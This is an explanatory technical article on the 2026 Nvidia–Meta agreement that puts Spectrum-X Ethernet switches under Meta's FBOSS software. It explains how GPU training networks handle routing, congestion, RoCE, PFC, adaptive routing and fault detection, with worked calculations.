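# Nvidia Spectrum-X Ethernet in Meta's FBOSS switch platform

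## The February 2026 agreement and the network it concerns

Spectrum-X is Nvidia's Ethernet networking platform for connecting AI chips inside data centers. FBOSS, short for Facebook Open Switching System, is the software Meta wrote to run its data center switches. On February 17, 2026, the two companies announced a broad multiyear agreement that includes combining these products, with FBOSS running on switches that contain Nvidia chips.

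Ethernet is the standard technology for wired networks, including those in offices. Training a large AI model puts unusual demands on a network because thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the processors that do most of the arithmetic) have to exchange results constantly, so a slow network holds back the whole cluster. To address this, Nvidia sells a full set of networking parts designed to work together. Meta has preferred to design its own switches, write its own software and buy chips from several makers. The agreement puts some of Nvidia's set into Meta's design, but it is not obvious from the companies' announcements how much.

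### What the companies announced

Most of the agreement concerns processors. According to Reuters' *Nvidia to sell Meta millions of chips in multiyear deal* (2026), Nvidia will sell Meta millions of AI chips from its Blackwell generation, which was then on the market, and from the next generation, Rubin. The sale also includes Nvidia's Grace and Vera central processing units (CPUs, the general-purpose chips that run everyday software), some of them in standalone computers. The CPUs drew much of the attention because, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Deepens Nvidia Ties With Pact for ‘Millions’ of Chips* (2026), Meta had not previously planned to rely on standalone Grace computers. Bloomberg mentioned the network only in a phrase, and Reuters did not mention it.

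The two companies' announcements cover the networking in two sentences. In its release of February 17, Nvidia listed the integration of Spectrum-X Ethernet switches for Meta's FBOSS platform alongside the GPUs and CPUs. The other sentence appears in both announcements. In Meta's wording, the company has adopted the Spectrum-X platform "across its infrastructure footprint to provide AI-scale networking" (Meta, 2026). Meta's announcement does not mention FBOSS.

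Of the two sentences, the one about FBOSS is the safer guide because it is narrower. It covers only switches that run Meta's software, and it would be true if Meta put a single model of Nvidia-based switch into service. The "footprint" sentence covers a platform that, by Nvidia's definition, also includes network cards, and "across" could mean every data center Meta owns or a handful of them. It cannot mean that Nvidia's chips run the whole network. Eight months later, *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026) described Meta's newest switch, which came in two versions, one with a chip from Nvidia and one with a chip from Broadcom, Nvidia's chief rival in switching.

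### What was already public

Nvidia (2025) had already announced the FBOSS part of the agreement on October 13, 2025, when it said that Meta would integrate Spectrum Ethernet switches into its network for FBOSS. Gaya Nagarajan, Meta's vice president of networking engineering, identified the hardware as the Minipack3N, a switch that Meta designed around Nvidia's Spectrum-4 chip. Meta's engineers confirmed this the same day in *OCP Summit 2025* (2025), written for the yearly summit of the Open Compute Project, the industry body through which companies share data center hardware designs. Meta's newsroom repeated the news for a general audience that week in *Open Hardware Is the Future of AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2025).

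Even then, the two companies described the step differently. Nvidia said Meta and Oracle were "standardizing" on Spectrum-X switches, while Meta's engineers presented the Minipack3N as an addition to a range that already included switches with Broadcom and Cisco chips. Meta's account is more believable because it names the other models. Computer Weekly's *Nvidia scores Meta and Oracle for networking fabric* (2025) added that the purpose was a unified network for AI and other workloads. That purpose does not appear in Nvidia's release or Meta's two posts, and may have come from the press briefing Nvidia held before the summit.

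The February 2026 agreement mainly added commitment. Meta already had a switch with an Nvidia chip in October 2025, but the agreement made the networking part of a multiyear, multigenerational purchase and put Meta on record as a user of the platform under its full name. The February announcements were less technically specific than the October ones, since they named no switch or chip. Publicity may partly explain the lack of detail. Moorhead, an analyst cited by Reuters, thought Nvidia had probably highlighted the deal to show that it was keeping a large customer while Meta was developing its own AI chips and talking to Google about using Google's.

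The companies did not disclose a price, the number of switches or a timetable for installing them. They also did not name the generation of switch chip, which has since become partly clear. *Nvidia backs open standards for AI factory builds* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Meta said in October 2026 it was adopting the newer Spectrum-6. The companies did not say whether Meta had promised Nvidia any exclusivity, but any such promise was limited. A week after the announcement, Meta agreed to buy AI chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD, according to *Meta signs AI chips deal that could go up to $100 billion* (Chapman, 2026), and the Broadcom version of Meta's newest switch suggests that any exclusivity did not cover the network either.

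### From one GPU to another

The parts of the network are easiest to understand by following one piece of data through it. Suppose a GPU in one rack has finished a calculation and must send 10 megabytes of results to a GPU in another.

The data leaves through a network card (NIC), the device that connects a server or GPU to the network. Nvidia calls the cards it makes for AI "SuperNICs" and sells them under the name ConnectX. The card fetches the results from the GPU's memory and cuts them into packets of a few kilobytes at most, so 10 megabytes becomes a few thousand packets, each with the address of the destination at its front. At 800 gigabits per second, the speed of the cards in Nvidia's recent systems, sending them all takes

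$$\frac{10 \times 10^6 \text{ bytes} \times 8 \text{ bits}}{800 \times 10^9 \text{ bits per second}} = 100 \text{ microseconds.}$$

That is one ten-thousandth of a second. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia's own technical paper on the platform, reports transfer times of the same order of magnitude, where even brief congestion causes a noticeable delay.

The packets travel from the card over a cable to a leaf switch, the kind of switch that the cards connect to directly. The switch chip, or ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit, a chip made for one job), reads each packet's address, looks it up in a table, and sends the packet out through one of the switch's ports. A packet for a GPU on the same leaf would go straight back down, but here the destination GPU is on another leaf, so the packet has to go up.

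The spine switches sit above the leaves and connect to other switches, not to GPUs. Every leaf has a link to every spine, so a leaf can send each packet to its destination through any of dozens of spines. The choice of spine is the only real one on the route, and much of what distinguishes Spectrum-X from ordinary Ethernet is how the chip makes it. The spine then passes the packet to the leaf that serves the destination, that leaf passes it to the right card, and the card writes the contents into the second GPU's memory.

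Packets that travel through different spines may arrive out of order. The cards in Spectrum-X handle this by writing each packet to its final place in memory as it arrives, instead of holding early packets until the late ones arrive. On Nvidia's test clusters of about a thousand GPUs, Khashab and colleagues measured a delay of 8 to 9 microseconds for the slowest one percent of packets, with the network running at 98% of its theoretical speed.

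FBOSS is a network operating system, the software on a switch that fills in the chip's forwarding table, watches the links and reports faults. It runs on a small, ordinary processor beside the switch chip and does not handle the traffic passing through. If a cable fails, FBOSS detects the failure and updates the table, while the chip keeps forwarding packets at hardware speed. Running Nvidia's switches "under FBOSS" therefore means that Meta's software configures Nvidia's chips, which forward the packets. FBOSS controls the chips through the Switch Abstraction Interface (SAI), an open set of commands meant to let the same network operating system drive chips from different makers.

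The whole arrangement of switches and links is a fabric. Its size depends on how many ports a switch has. Take a switch of the Minipack3N's class, with a capacity of 51.2 terabits per second, which is 64 ports at 800 gigabits each. To keep the leaves from becoming a bottleneck, each one needs as much capacity upward as downward: 32 ports for GPUs and 32 for spines. Each of the 32 spines can then reach 64 leaves, and the fabric tops out at

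$$64 \text{ leaves} \times 32 \text{ GPUs} = 2{,}048 \text{ GPUs.}$$

Connecting more than 2,048 GPUs needs a third layer of switches or a more efficient way of using the ports. Those 2,048 GPUs take 96 switches (64 leaves and 32 spines), or roughly one for every 21 GPUs. A million GPUs in separate fabrics of this size would take about 47,000 switches, not counting any that join the fabrics together. Nvidia's share of Meta's switches could be anywhere from a small fraction of that number to most of it, and the February announcements do not narrow the range.

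### Scale-up, scale-out and scale-across

The route from leaf to spine and back is part of the scale-out network, which connects GPUs in different racks. Spectrum-X is mainly a scale-out technology, and Meta also describes its newest Nvidia-based switch as a scale-out switch.

Inside a rack, or a small group of racks, GPUs are usually also connected by a much faster scale-up network, which lets them work almost as one large processor. Nvidia uses its own technology, NVLink, for this. Meta uses Ethernet in systems with its own AI chips. Its MTIA 300 system has a scale-up switch called Tahan, which gives each chip 6.4 terabits per second, according to Sunkad and Baldonado. That is eight times the 800 gigabits per second that a GPU gets from the scale-out network in Nvidia's Blackwell-era design. The comparison is rough because the machines are different, but it shows why software tries to keep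 the heaviest exchanges within the rack.

Scale-across networks connect whole buildings or sites for training jobs too large for one data center. Meta does this with another tier of switches above the spines, which it calls backend aggregation. Nvidia's product for this is Spectrum-XGS, which it counts as part of the Spectrum-X platform and promotes for linking data centers in different cities or on different continents. Neither February sentence specifies which of these networks Meta meant.

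### Spectrum and Spectrum-X

Spectrum followed by a number is the name of a switch chip. The Minipack3N uses Spectrum-4, and its successor uses Spectrum-6. Nvidia also uses the name for complete switches containing the chip. Spectrum-X is the platform, which consists of the switches, Nvidia's network cards and the software that coordinates them. In its blog post on Spectrum-6, Nvidia says the chip combines with the ConnectX-9 SuperNIC to form the next generation of Spectrum-X.

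The difference matters because the switch chip and the card do different jobs. In the design that Khashab and colleagues describe, the chip picks a path for each packet within one network. The card sends more slowly when a destination is receiving more than it can take, and it spreads packets over several separate parallel networks, known as planes. A company that bought the chip and used it with someone else's cards would get only the path selection from Nvidia and would have to find the card's two functions elsewhere. It would also have no particular reason to expect the 98% that Nvidia's engineers measured, because they tested the chip and the card together.

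Nvidia does not require the complete set. The same blog post advertises support for open network operating systems and a choice of methods for moving data between machines. But Nvidia's publicity tends to blur the distinction between the chip and the platform, and the press has blurred it further. In the October 2025 release, Nagarajan spoke of integrating "NVIDIA Spectrum Ethernet" into the Minipack3N. Computer Weekly printed the name as "Spectrum-X Ethernet", which refers to the platform rather than the chip. In February Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went further and spoke of bringing "the full NVIDIA platform" to Meta's researchers and engineers.

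A 2025 account by Meta's engineers suggests something less than that. It describes a switch they designed themselves, running their own software, with a Spectrum-4 chip inside, and does not mention Nvidia's network cards in connection with it. Another of Meta's fabrics uses network cards from several suppliers. These details hint that Meta buys the chip and ignores the rest of Spectrum-X, but they don't establish it.

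At least the newer clusters probably use Nvidia's network cards as well as its switches. *Nvidia opens Vera Rubin architecture to help scale AI factories* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces a list of Nvidia's announcements at the October 2026 summit, and the entry on Meta includes both the Spectrum-X SuperNIC and Spectrum-6. Mitchell reported that the joint work also centers on Nvidia's technique for dividing GPU traffic among up to eight planes. In Nvidia's design, the card divides the traffic. Neither report gives the number of cards or identifies the clusters they went into.

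## Why a slow network leaves GPUs idle

GPUs in a training job exchange data mostly through collective operations, in which many GPUs take part and all must finish before any can continue. The most important here are all-reduce, which adds up results from every GPU and gives each one the total, and all-to-all, in which every GPU sends a different piece of data to every other GPU.

### All-reduce and the slowest link

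In data parallelism, the simplest way to divide the work, each GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the training data. At the end of a step, each GPU has a long list of gradients, numbers that indicate how each of the model's parameters should change. The copies have to stay identical, so every GPU needs the sum of all the lists.

The crude way to get it is for each GPU to send its whole list to every other GPU. For a list of 8 GB and 1,024 GPUs, that would mean more than 8 terabytes from each GPU at every step. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, a tutorial on training traffic, explain the usual alternative, which arranges the GPUs in a ring and cuts each list into as many chunks as there are GPUs. In the first phase, reduce-scatter, each GPU passes a chunk to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. With N GPUs,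 each one holds a finished chunk after N − 1 rounds. In the all-gather phase, the finished chunks travel around the ring for another N − 1 rounds, until every GPU has all of them. If S is the amount of data per GPU and B is the speed of each link, a round takes S/N divided by B, and the whole exchange takes about

$$T \approx \frac{2(N-1)}{N} \times \frac{S}{B}.$$

The number of GPUs hardly affects the result in a large group, because the first factor is always just under 2. The formula gives almost the same time for 128 GPUs as for 1,024, so it makes little difference that Meta's collectives usually span at most a few hundred GPUs, even in jobs that use tens of thousands (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale*, 2024). A cleverer scheme can't send much less data either. A theorem by Patarasuk and Yuan, restated in *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline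 Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023), shows that in any all-reduce at least one participant must send 2(N − 1)/N times S. As long as the GPUs do the adding themselves, only reducing the data or using a faster network will shorten the exchange.

Take 1,024 GPUs with 8 GB each and links of 50 GB/s (400 gigabits per second):

$$T \approx \frac{2 \times 1{,}023}{1{,}024} \times \frac{8}{50} \approx 0.32 \text{ seconds.}$$

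The exchange takes 2,046 rounds of 156 microseconds, and every GPU passes on 7.8 MB in each round. If one link drops to half speed, each chunk takes 312 microseconds to cross it. The next GPU cannot forward data it has not received, so the delay spreads around the ring until every GPU is waiting on that link, and the exchange takes 0.64 seconds.

If each step also includes 1.28 seconds of computation that does not overlap with the exchange, the step grows from 1.60 to 1.92 seconds for all 1,024 GPUs. Losing about 0.05% of the ring's total link capacity therefore reduces the cluster's output by 17%.

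Because of its assumption about overlap, the example overstates the idle time in many real jobs. Training software tries to exchange data while the GPUs compute. If it could do this for all the data here, the slow link would cause no delay, but it rarely can. Gradients are relatively easy to exchange in the background, but large models also use tensor parallelism, which splits the arithmetic of a single layer across several GPUs. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPUs typically have to stop computing during tensor-parallel exchanges.

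Adding GPUs also makes it more likely that at least one transfer in a round will be slow. Suppose each transfer has a one in a thousand chance of being slow. A round of 1,000 transfers then has a 63% chance of including at least one slow transfer, and a round of 10,000 is almost certain to. Since the slowest transfer determines how long the round lasts, engineers judge a training network more by its tail latency, the delay of its slowest packets, than by its average latency.

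Much current software runs reduce-scatter and all-gather as separate operations, partly to save memory. In a 2,048-GPU run of Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B model, those two operations carried 99.7% of the bytes, according to *NIXT* (2026), a paper on a tool for tracing collectives. About 70% of the bytes traveled only through network cards, and nearly all the rest stayed on NVLink. The share that crosses the network depends heavily on how engineers divide the model. In GPT-style models of 39 to 145 billion parameters, Li and colleagues attributed more than 99% of the traffic to tensor parallelism, which engineers usually confine to a single server.

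### All-to-all

Mixture-of-experts models commonly use all-to-all. They send each token (a word or part of one) to only a few of many specialist subnetworks, called experts. The experts sit on different GPUs, so one all-to-all sends the tokens to them before each expert layer, and another brings the tokens back after it. Training repeats both when it computes the gradients. The model selects the experts as it runs, so the amount of data sent between any two GPUs changes from one batch to the next. Meta's recommendation models also use all-to-all.

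Each GPU in a ring receives from one neighbor, but in an all-to-all many GPUs may send to the same receiver at once, which is called incast. The link into the receiver then becomes a bottleneck, however well the switches choose paths. In Meta's 128-GPU jobs, Gangidi and colleagues measured 65.6 MB of data waiting in a leaf switch during all-to-all, against 13 MB during all-reduce. However, ordinary Ethernet spreads all-to-all traffic over its links fairly well because that traffic consists of many separate flows, while all-reduce has only a few large ones.

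### Collisions on ordinary Ethernet

When a leaf switch has several equally good links toward a destination, it usually chooses one by equal-cost multipath (ECMP). The switch hashes a flow's addresses and port numbers into an effectively random number, which determines the link. Every packet of the flow then takes that link, however busy it is. This works well for web traffic, where thousands of small flows spread roughly evenly across the links. But a training job produces only a handful of flows, each able to fill a link by itself for a few milliseconds.

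Consider eight such flows and eight links. There is exactly enough room, but only if no two flows share a link, and the chance of that is

$$\frac{8!}{8^8} = \frac{40{,}320}{16{,}777{,}216} \approx 0.24\%.$$

Each link has a (7/8)⁸ chance of receiving no flow, or about 34%, so on average about a third of the links are idle while the flows share the rest. In about half of all cases, at least one link receives three or more flows. If one of those flows belongs to the all-reduce in the earlier example, it runs at a third of its normal speed at best. The exchange then takes 0.96 seconds and the step takes 2.24 seconds, even though the network has no fault and plenty of spare capacity.

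Khashab and colleagues measured the same effect in traffic between 64 servers over links that could carry about 385 gigabits per second. With ECMP, the median pair of GPUs reached 300 gigabits per second, and some pairs fell to 25. They then trained a version of the DeepSeek-V3 model on 16 servers. A training step took 735 milliseconds on conventional Ethernet and 667 on Spectrum-X, whose switches choose a path for each packet. When 16 more servers added unrelated traffic, the step time on conventional Ethernet rose to 1.18 seconds, while on Spectrum-X it barely changed.

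Nvidia ran these tests itself, against a weak baseline: a conventional network with plain ECMP and a standard congestion control method. By 2024 Meta had moved beyond plain ECMP and stopped using that congestion control method in its newer clusters. The tests are therefore better evidence of how standard equipment performs without special tuning than of what Meta gained by buying Nvidia's chips.

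### Why RoCE makes it worse

Standard RoCE doesn't allow the obvious fix for collisions, which is to spread each flow's packets over all the links. RoCE is RDMA (remote direct memory access) carried over Ethernet. RDMA lets a network card write data straight into another machine's memory without involving the main processors. Meta chose RoCE for most of its AI capacity (Meta, 2024).

RoCE inherited its rules from InfiniBand, a specialized network common in supercomputers, on which packets arrive in order and are almost never lost. *Datacenter Ethernet and RDMA* (Hoefler, Roweth and colleagues, 2023) explains that if packet 5 arrives before packet 4, the receiving card treats packet 4 as lost and discards everything after it, and the sender repeats everything from packet 4 onward. At 800 gigabits per second and a round trip of 3.6 microseconds, each such event wastes about 360 kilobytes. The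 paper estimates that actual transmission errors waste only about 0.00013% of bandwidth. But packets that take different paths often arrive out of order, so a standard RoCE flow has to stay on the one path a hash assigns it, even if that path is congested. *RDMACell* (2026), a proposal for spreading RDMA traffic in software, still describes this as the normal arrangement.

RoCE also needs a network that does not drop packets, but an Ethernet switch normally drops them when its buffers fill. Priority flow control (PFC) prevents this by letting a switch pause the neighbor that is sending to it. However, a pause stops an entire class of traffic, and there are only eight classes. Suppose flows A and B are in the same class and share a link, and B is headed for a congested port farther on. B's packets fill the buffer at the end of the shared link, and the switch there sends a pause. This stops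 A too, although its own route is clear. Packets then pile up at the previous switch, which may send its own pause, and congestion spreads toward the senders. In bad cases, it can jam much of the network, which is called a PFC storm.

Engineers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Khashab and colleagues reported no storms in more than two years of running Spectrum-X, which uses PFC. A team from OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies turned PFC off in their largest training clusters, partly because one collective's pauses held up another's packets (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026, *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*). Both accounts can be right, because pauses can slow a job long before they cause a storm.

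### What Meta tried

Meta ran into most of these problems in its own clusters. It had chosen RoCE because training software already used RDMA commands, and because Ethernet let the company reuse existing designs and buy from several suppliers. Gangidi and colleagues describe the routing methods Meta tried over several years.

ECMP performed poorly from the start, as Meta's engineers had expected. For the first few years they instead deployed path pinning, which assigned each packet a fixed path according to its destination. This worked as long as a single job filled each rack and no link failed. But jobs often occupied half a rack, which left some uplinks crowded and others empty and slowed training by more than 30%. When links failed, ECMP reassigned their flows, which collided with others. Meta first fixed the slowdown by doubling the capacity between the leaf and spine switches, but this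 required building twice as much network.

The engineers then returned to ECMP and gave it more flows to distribute. RDMA traffic runs over queue pairs, the connections between two network cards, and Meta changed its software to split the traffic between two cards across several queue pairs. The benefit was limited at first because some queue pairs had identical port numbers and therefore identical hashes. Meta then configured its switches to include the queue pair number in the hash, a method it called Enhanced ECMP. Together the two changes made all-reduce up to 40% faster. Collisions still depended on chance, however, and the number of queue pairs had to be set for each type of job (4 for recommendation models and 16 for language models).

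Meta also built a central controller that collected data on links, traffic and job placement and computed a new set of paths about every 30 seconds. In a test with 16 uplinks, Enhanced ECMP loaded the links from 40% to 90%, while the controller kept them all at about 80% and collectives ran 5 to 10% faster. In one group of clusters, the controller let Meta cut the extra uplink capacity from 100% to 12.5% without losing performance. But the controller did worse when several links failed at once, which happened more often than the engineers had expected, and it was complicated to run. Meta kept it for most recommendation clusters and used Enhanced ECMP in its largest networks, including those for language models.

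The last method in the paper, flowlet switching, was still in testing. It waits for a short gap in a flow and then moves the flow to a less busy link. With gaps of 256 to 512 microseconds, fewer than one packet per second arrived out of order, and performance roughly matched the central controller's with less work for operators.

The usual congestion control method for RoCE is DCQCN, in which switches mark packets when queues build up and the receiver tells the sender to slow down. On Meta's 200-gigabit networks, strict settings reduced throughput, while looser ones gained at most 3% and made PFC pauses two to three times worse. On the 400-gigabit networks, new network card firmware also introduced bugs, and Meta gave up on DCQCN there.

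Meta relied instead on the collective library, the software that carries out collective operations. A sender could transmit only after the receiver signaled that it had a free buffer, which limited how much data was in flight. Meta tested this by having 16 machines send to one. With an ordinary traffic generator, the receiver's leaf switch sent 350,000 pauses a second to the spine, the spine passed on 183,000 a second, and the sending cards spent 10% of the time paused. With the collective library, there were no pauses. Gangidi and colleagues cautioned that this might not work everywhere, because it could depend on the relative speeds of GPU and network.

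Meta had to change how its GPUs exchanged data for Llama 4. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) explains that copying data through intermediate buffers took up GPU resources and added delay, so Meta wrote a new library that sends data directly from one GPU's memory to another's. But without those buffers, GPUs could put far too much data on the network at once. The library therefore limits the data in flight on each connection, with tighter limits for nearby GPUs and looser ones for those in other buildings. With DCQCN still off, these limits, the load balancing from 2024 and changes to the spine switches together cut the buildup in switch buffers by a factor of ten compared with Llama 3.

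Routing has since moved toward spreading individual packets. *Congestion Control for Spraying with Congested Paths* (2025) lists Enhanced ECMP among the methods prone to collisions in modern training. Nvidia's platform spreads packets in its switches and network cards. MetaRoCE, the transport Meta published in August 2026, also spreads packets, but it works from the network card and without PFC. Older Meta clusters probably still use the 2024 methods, since Meta used them to train Llama 4.

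### Time lost in large training runs

The share of training time spent on communication varies widely. In production data from an unnamed company, Li and colleagues found that communication took up to 20% of each training step for one model and up to 55% for another, on 384 to 1,664 GPUs. The GPUs were probably idle for less time than this, because some communication may have overlapped with computation.

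The engineers who trained Apertus, a Swiss language model, also found that communication limited them more than processor speed. After extensive tuning, their 70-billion-parameter model ran on 4,096 GPUs at about 80% of the speed that perfect scaling would have given, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026). The network did not cause all of the 20% loss.

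Outright failures add to the loss. Meta's Llama 3 training run, on 16,384 GPUs, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. The network caused only a minority of these. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) attributes 47% to faults in the GPUs and their memory. Meta still kept the job doing useful work more than 90% of the time.

In larger clusters, link failures are frequent even when each link is very reliable. If each link between a card and a switch lasts five years on average, one will fail about every 26 minutes in a cluster with 100,000 of them. *MCCL* (2026) cites a similar estimate and evidence that slowdowns caused by congestion last 72 minutes on average. In the 1,024-GPU example, a link running at half speed for 72 minutes would affect about 2,250 steps and waste about 205 GPU-hours.

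Araujo and colleagues recorded a case in an OpenAI job on 50,000 GPUs. A faulty optical transceiver on one switch made four links, three of which served machines in the job, repeatedly disconnect and reconnect. Throughput fell by about 25% for a minute and then recovered. Across 50,000 GPUs, that slowdown wasted about 208 GPU-hours, as much as the 72-minute slowdown in the smaller cluster. This network could route around faults, whereas on a conventional one, losing a card's only link can crash the job.

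### Inference

The network also affects inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, when the model is too large for one server. A chatbot usually produces its answer one token at a time, and each token has to pass through every layer before the next can start. A mixture-of-experts model with 50 expert layers needs 100 all-to-all exchanges per token. An extra 20 microseconds in each exchange would add 2 milliseconds per token, or 2 seconds to an answer of 1,000 tokens. *MetaRoCE* (Srinivasan, Spring and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta's engineers, also connects the network to response times.

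The exchanges are small, typically a few megabytes, so delay matters more than bandwidth. Si and colleagues found that preparing the transfers on the CPU could take longer than sending the data. Meta's new library reduced the time Llama 4 Maverick took to generate text by 15 to 80%, depending on how the model was spread across machines. This gain came from software, and faster switches would not have produced it. Latency between racks in the same part of a Meta data center is seven times as high as within a rack, and between buildings it is 30 times as high. An operator therefore has good reason to keep the pieces of a model close together when people are waiting for its answers.

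## How a Spectrum switch picks a path for each packet

To address the flow collisions that ECMP causes, Nvidia uses adaptive routing, in which the switch picks a port for each packet based on how busy the ports are at that moment. The switch makes this choice on the way up, from leaf to spine, because there is usually only one route back down.

### From arrival to departure

When a packet reaches a leaf switch, the chip looks up the destination and finds the group of ports that lead there. On a 64-port leaf with half its ports facing the spines, the group could contain 32 ports. As Khashab and colleagues describe it, the chip scores each port in the group by the amount of data waiting in its queue, which it samples more than once per microsecond. It sends the packet out through one of the least busy ports and keeps no record of the decision. It chooses again for the next packet of the same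 flow, which may well leave by another port.

The scores are deliberately coarse. In *Load Balancing for AI Training Workloads*, McClure, Cohen and colleagues (2025) simulated seven ways of spreading traffic, including one modeled on Spectrum-X. That method sorted ports into bands by how full their buffers were, with limits at 5, 10 and 20%, and picked a port at random from the emptiest band. With an 800 KB buffer, a port with two packets waiting and one with nine would count as equally free.

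Always choosing the shortest queue can make queues build up farther along the route. *Ofan* (McClure, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper by the same team, proves that when all machines send at the same steady rate, as they do in a collective operation, the packets of a flow can synchronize and keep returning to the same port. Queues farther along the route then grow in proportion to message size. In simulation, they grew more slowly with coarse bands, roughly with the square root of message size, probably because the random choices break up the pattern.

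### Why the choice has to be fast

Queue readings go out of date quickly. A 51.2-terabit-per-second switch can receive about 150 packets of 4 KB in 100 nanoseconds and about 1,500 in a microsecond. If the switch uses the same old reading to place all of them, it sends too many to the port that was emptiest at the time of the reading.

Khashab and colleagues simulated this effect on a switch with 256 outgoing ports. Queues stayed small when the decision lagged 100 nanoseconds behind the queue readings. They were almost five times as long with a lag of 1 microsecond, and grew no further beyond a lag of 2.5 microseconds because the choices had become effectively random. Queues of that length add about 20 microseconds to the delay of the slowest packets, more than twice the total delay of 8 to 9 microseconds that Nvidia measured on its hardware.

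Nvidia puts the decision in the switch chip mainly because software is too slow and a network card can detect congestion only after a signal has crossed the network and come back, which takes several microseconds. The argument holds for any method that reacts to individual queues, but reacting to them may not be necessary, since a card can also spread packets evenly without information about the queues.

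### Packets that arrive out of order

Adaptive routing works only if the receiving card can handle packets that arrive out of order. Spectrum-X cards do this by writing each packet straight to its place in memory. Suppose a message is split into packets, numbered from zero, that each carry 4,096 bytes of data. Packet 9 belongs 36,864 bytes from the start of the message. If it arrives before packet 8, a standard RoCE card would discard it, but a Spectrum-X card writes it at that position and leaves a 4,096-byte gap for packet 8.

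To do this, the card needs the memory location where each packet belongs. Araujo and colleagues describe a solution in MRC (Multipath Reliable Connection), the transport protocol that OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and others developed for very large clusters. Each MRC data packet carries its own memory address and a key that permits the card to write there.

The GPU must not read the message while parts of it are missing. Nvidia's cards therefore put the completion notices in order, even though the data arrived out of order, and applications need no changes. MRC also separates placing data from reporting that a transfer is complete, according to *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (2026).

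Some traffic, mainly control messages, still has to arrive in order. Khashab and colleagues found that more than 97% of traffic in production clusters did not need to, so the exceptions matter little. But a Spectrum switch can use per-packet routing only with network cards that accept packets out of order.

### Why Nvidia keeps the network lossless

Spraying packets over many paths makes it hard to tell when one is lost. If packets 9, 10 and 11 have arrived but packet 8 has not, packet 8 may be lost or just waiting in a longer queue. The sender wastes bandwidth if it resends the packet too early and delays the collective operation if it waits too long. In simulations by McClure and colleagues, the best threshold for declaring a loss was a gap of 6 packets for all-to-all traffic but 32 when each machine sent to a single partner.

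Nvidia avoids most of this guesswork by keeping PFC, the mechanism that pauses a sender before a buffer overflows. Congestion should then never cause a loss, so a missing packet in a healthy network is almost certainly late. Pauses can do harm, so Nvidia's congestion control is meant to slow senders before pauses spread, and a watchdog on the switch detects and breaks up any PFC storm.

MRC removes the ambiguity differently. It turns PFC off and has the receiver report exactly which packets arrived. A congested switch can also cut the data off a packet and rush the header to the receiver, which can then request the data again immediately. Araujo and colleagues argue that PFC and spraying work badly together because one flow can reach the last switch over hundreds of paths.

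They also measured how much pauses can slow traffic to uncongested machines. On a small cluster with Broadcom cards and switches, seven machines sent to one receiver while another flow went to an idle machine in the same rack. Under RoCE with PFC and DCQCN, that other flow lost about 25% of its throughput when each connection used one queue pair. With eight queue pairs, the average loss was smaller, but in some seconds throughput fell from 400 gigabits per second to 100. Under MRC, the flow lost no throughput.

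The experiment is good evidence against combining PFC with DCQCN, but weaker evidence against Spectrum-X, which uses PFC with its own congestion control instead of DCQCN. Khashab and colleagues did not report the same test on their system, although their tests with competing traffic suggest that pauses did little damage there.

### Failed links elsewhere in the network

When one of its own links fails, a Spectrum chip stops using that port within hundreds of nanoseconds. A failure one hop away is harder to handle because the switch has information only about its own queues, and the port leading toward the failure may appear free.

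Suppose a leaf can reach destination D through two spines, each with 400 gigabits per second of capacity to D, and the second spine's capacity drops to 200. Ordinary adaptive routing still splits D's traffic about evenly. Once the total exceeds 400 gigabits per second, the second spine receives more than it can forward, and a queue builds up there that the leaf cannot detect. Sending twice as much traffic through the first spine as through the second would allow a total of 600 gigabits per second.

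Weighted adaptive routing produces such a split. The switches announce the failure to each other over BGP (Border Gateway Protocol, which they use to exchange routes), and their software calculates how much capacity remains on each route to D. The chip then combines these weights with its queue readings for every packet. As D's packets fill the queue toward the first spine, the chip shifts packets for other destinations to the second without further instructions.

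The weakness is the time BGP takes to update routes. McClure and colleagues cite reports of hundreds of microseconds to hundreds of milliseconds, while a collective may last only a millisecond or so. They simulated a network in which each link had a 1% chance of failing. If the switches had already updated their routes, spraying from the switch and spraying from the card performed about equally well. If they had not, spraying from the card performed better, because the card detected which paths were losing packets and stopped using them. For all-to-all traffic, spraying from the switch performed as well only when new routes took effect within about ten round trips, or roughly 60 microseconds in the simulated network.

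The simulation put the switch at somewhat of a disadvantage, since it delayed even the switch's reaction to its own broken links. Khashab and colleagues found a much smaller problem when they simulated 64,000 GPUs on a single plane. Links failed ten times a minute for ten seconds each, the failures never reached BGP, and the slowest collectives showed no visible delay. However, at most ten links were broken at once among tens of thousands, far fewer than 1%. Slow updates are therefore a minor issue when a few links are unstable but a serious one when many fail together.

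### Even traffic as a fault detector

Adaptive routing also helps engineers find faults. Because it spreads traffic evenly, all the uplinks of a healthy leaf should carry nearly the same load, so a port with a clearly different load suggests a problem. Nvidia's engineers compare traffic across a switch's uplinks, whole planes and other groups that should match. They have traced uneven traffic to misconfigured cards, switches and collective libraries.

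A damaged cable or failing transceiver may drop a few packets while the switch still reports the link as healthy. Engineers call this a gray failure. Adaptive routing makes it worse, because nearly every flow sends some packets over the bad link. In *SpraySense*, Krebs, Amir and colleagues (2026) simulated an all-reduce among eight participants across eight spines, with one link dropping 3% of its packets. An affected flow lost only 0.375% of its packets, but the slowest 1% of collectives took 14.7% longer.

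In their detector, the destination leaf switch counts how many packets of a flow arrive from each spine. If a flow has 100,000 packets spread over 32 spines, about 3,125 should arrive from each. Random spraying alone makes that number vary by about 55, enough to hide a link that loses 1.5% of its packets, or about 47. In a flow a hundred times as large, the same loss rate would be obvious, because about 4,700 packets would be missing against a random variation of about 550. In a network with 64 spines, the detector found a 1.5% loss within one training step of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 0.5% loss within five.

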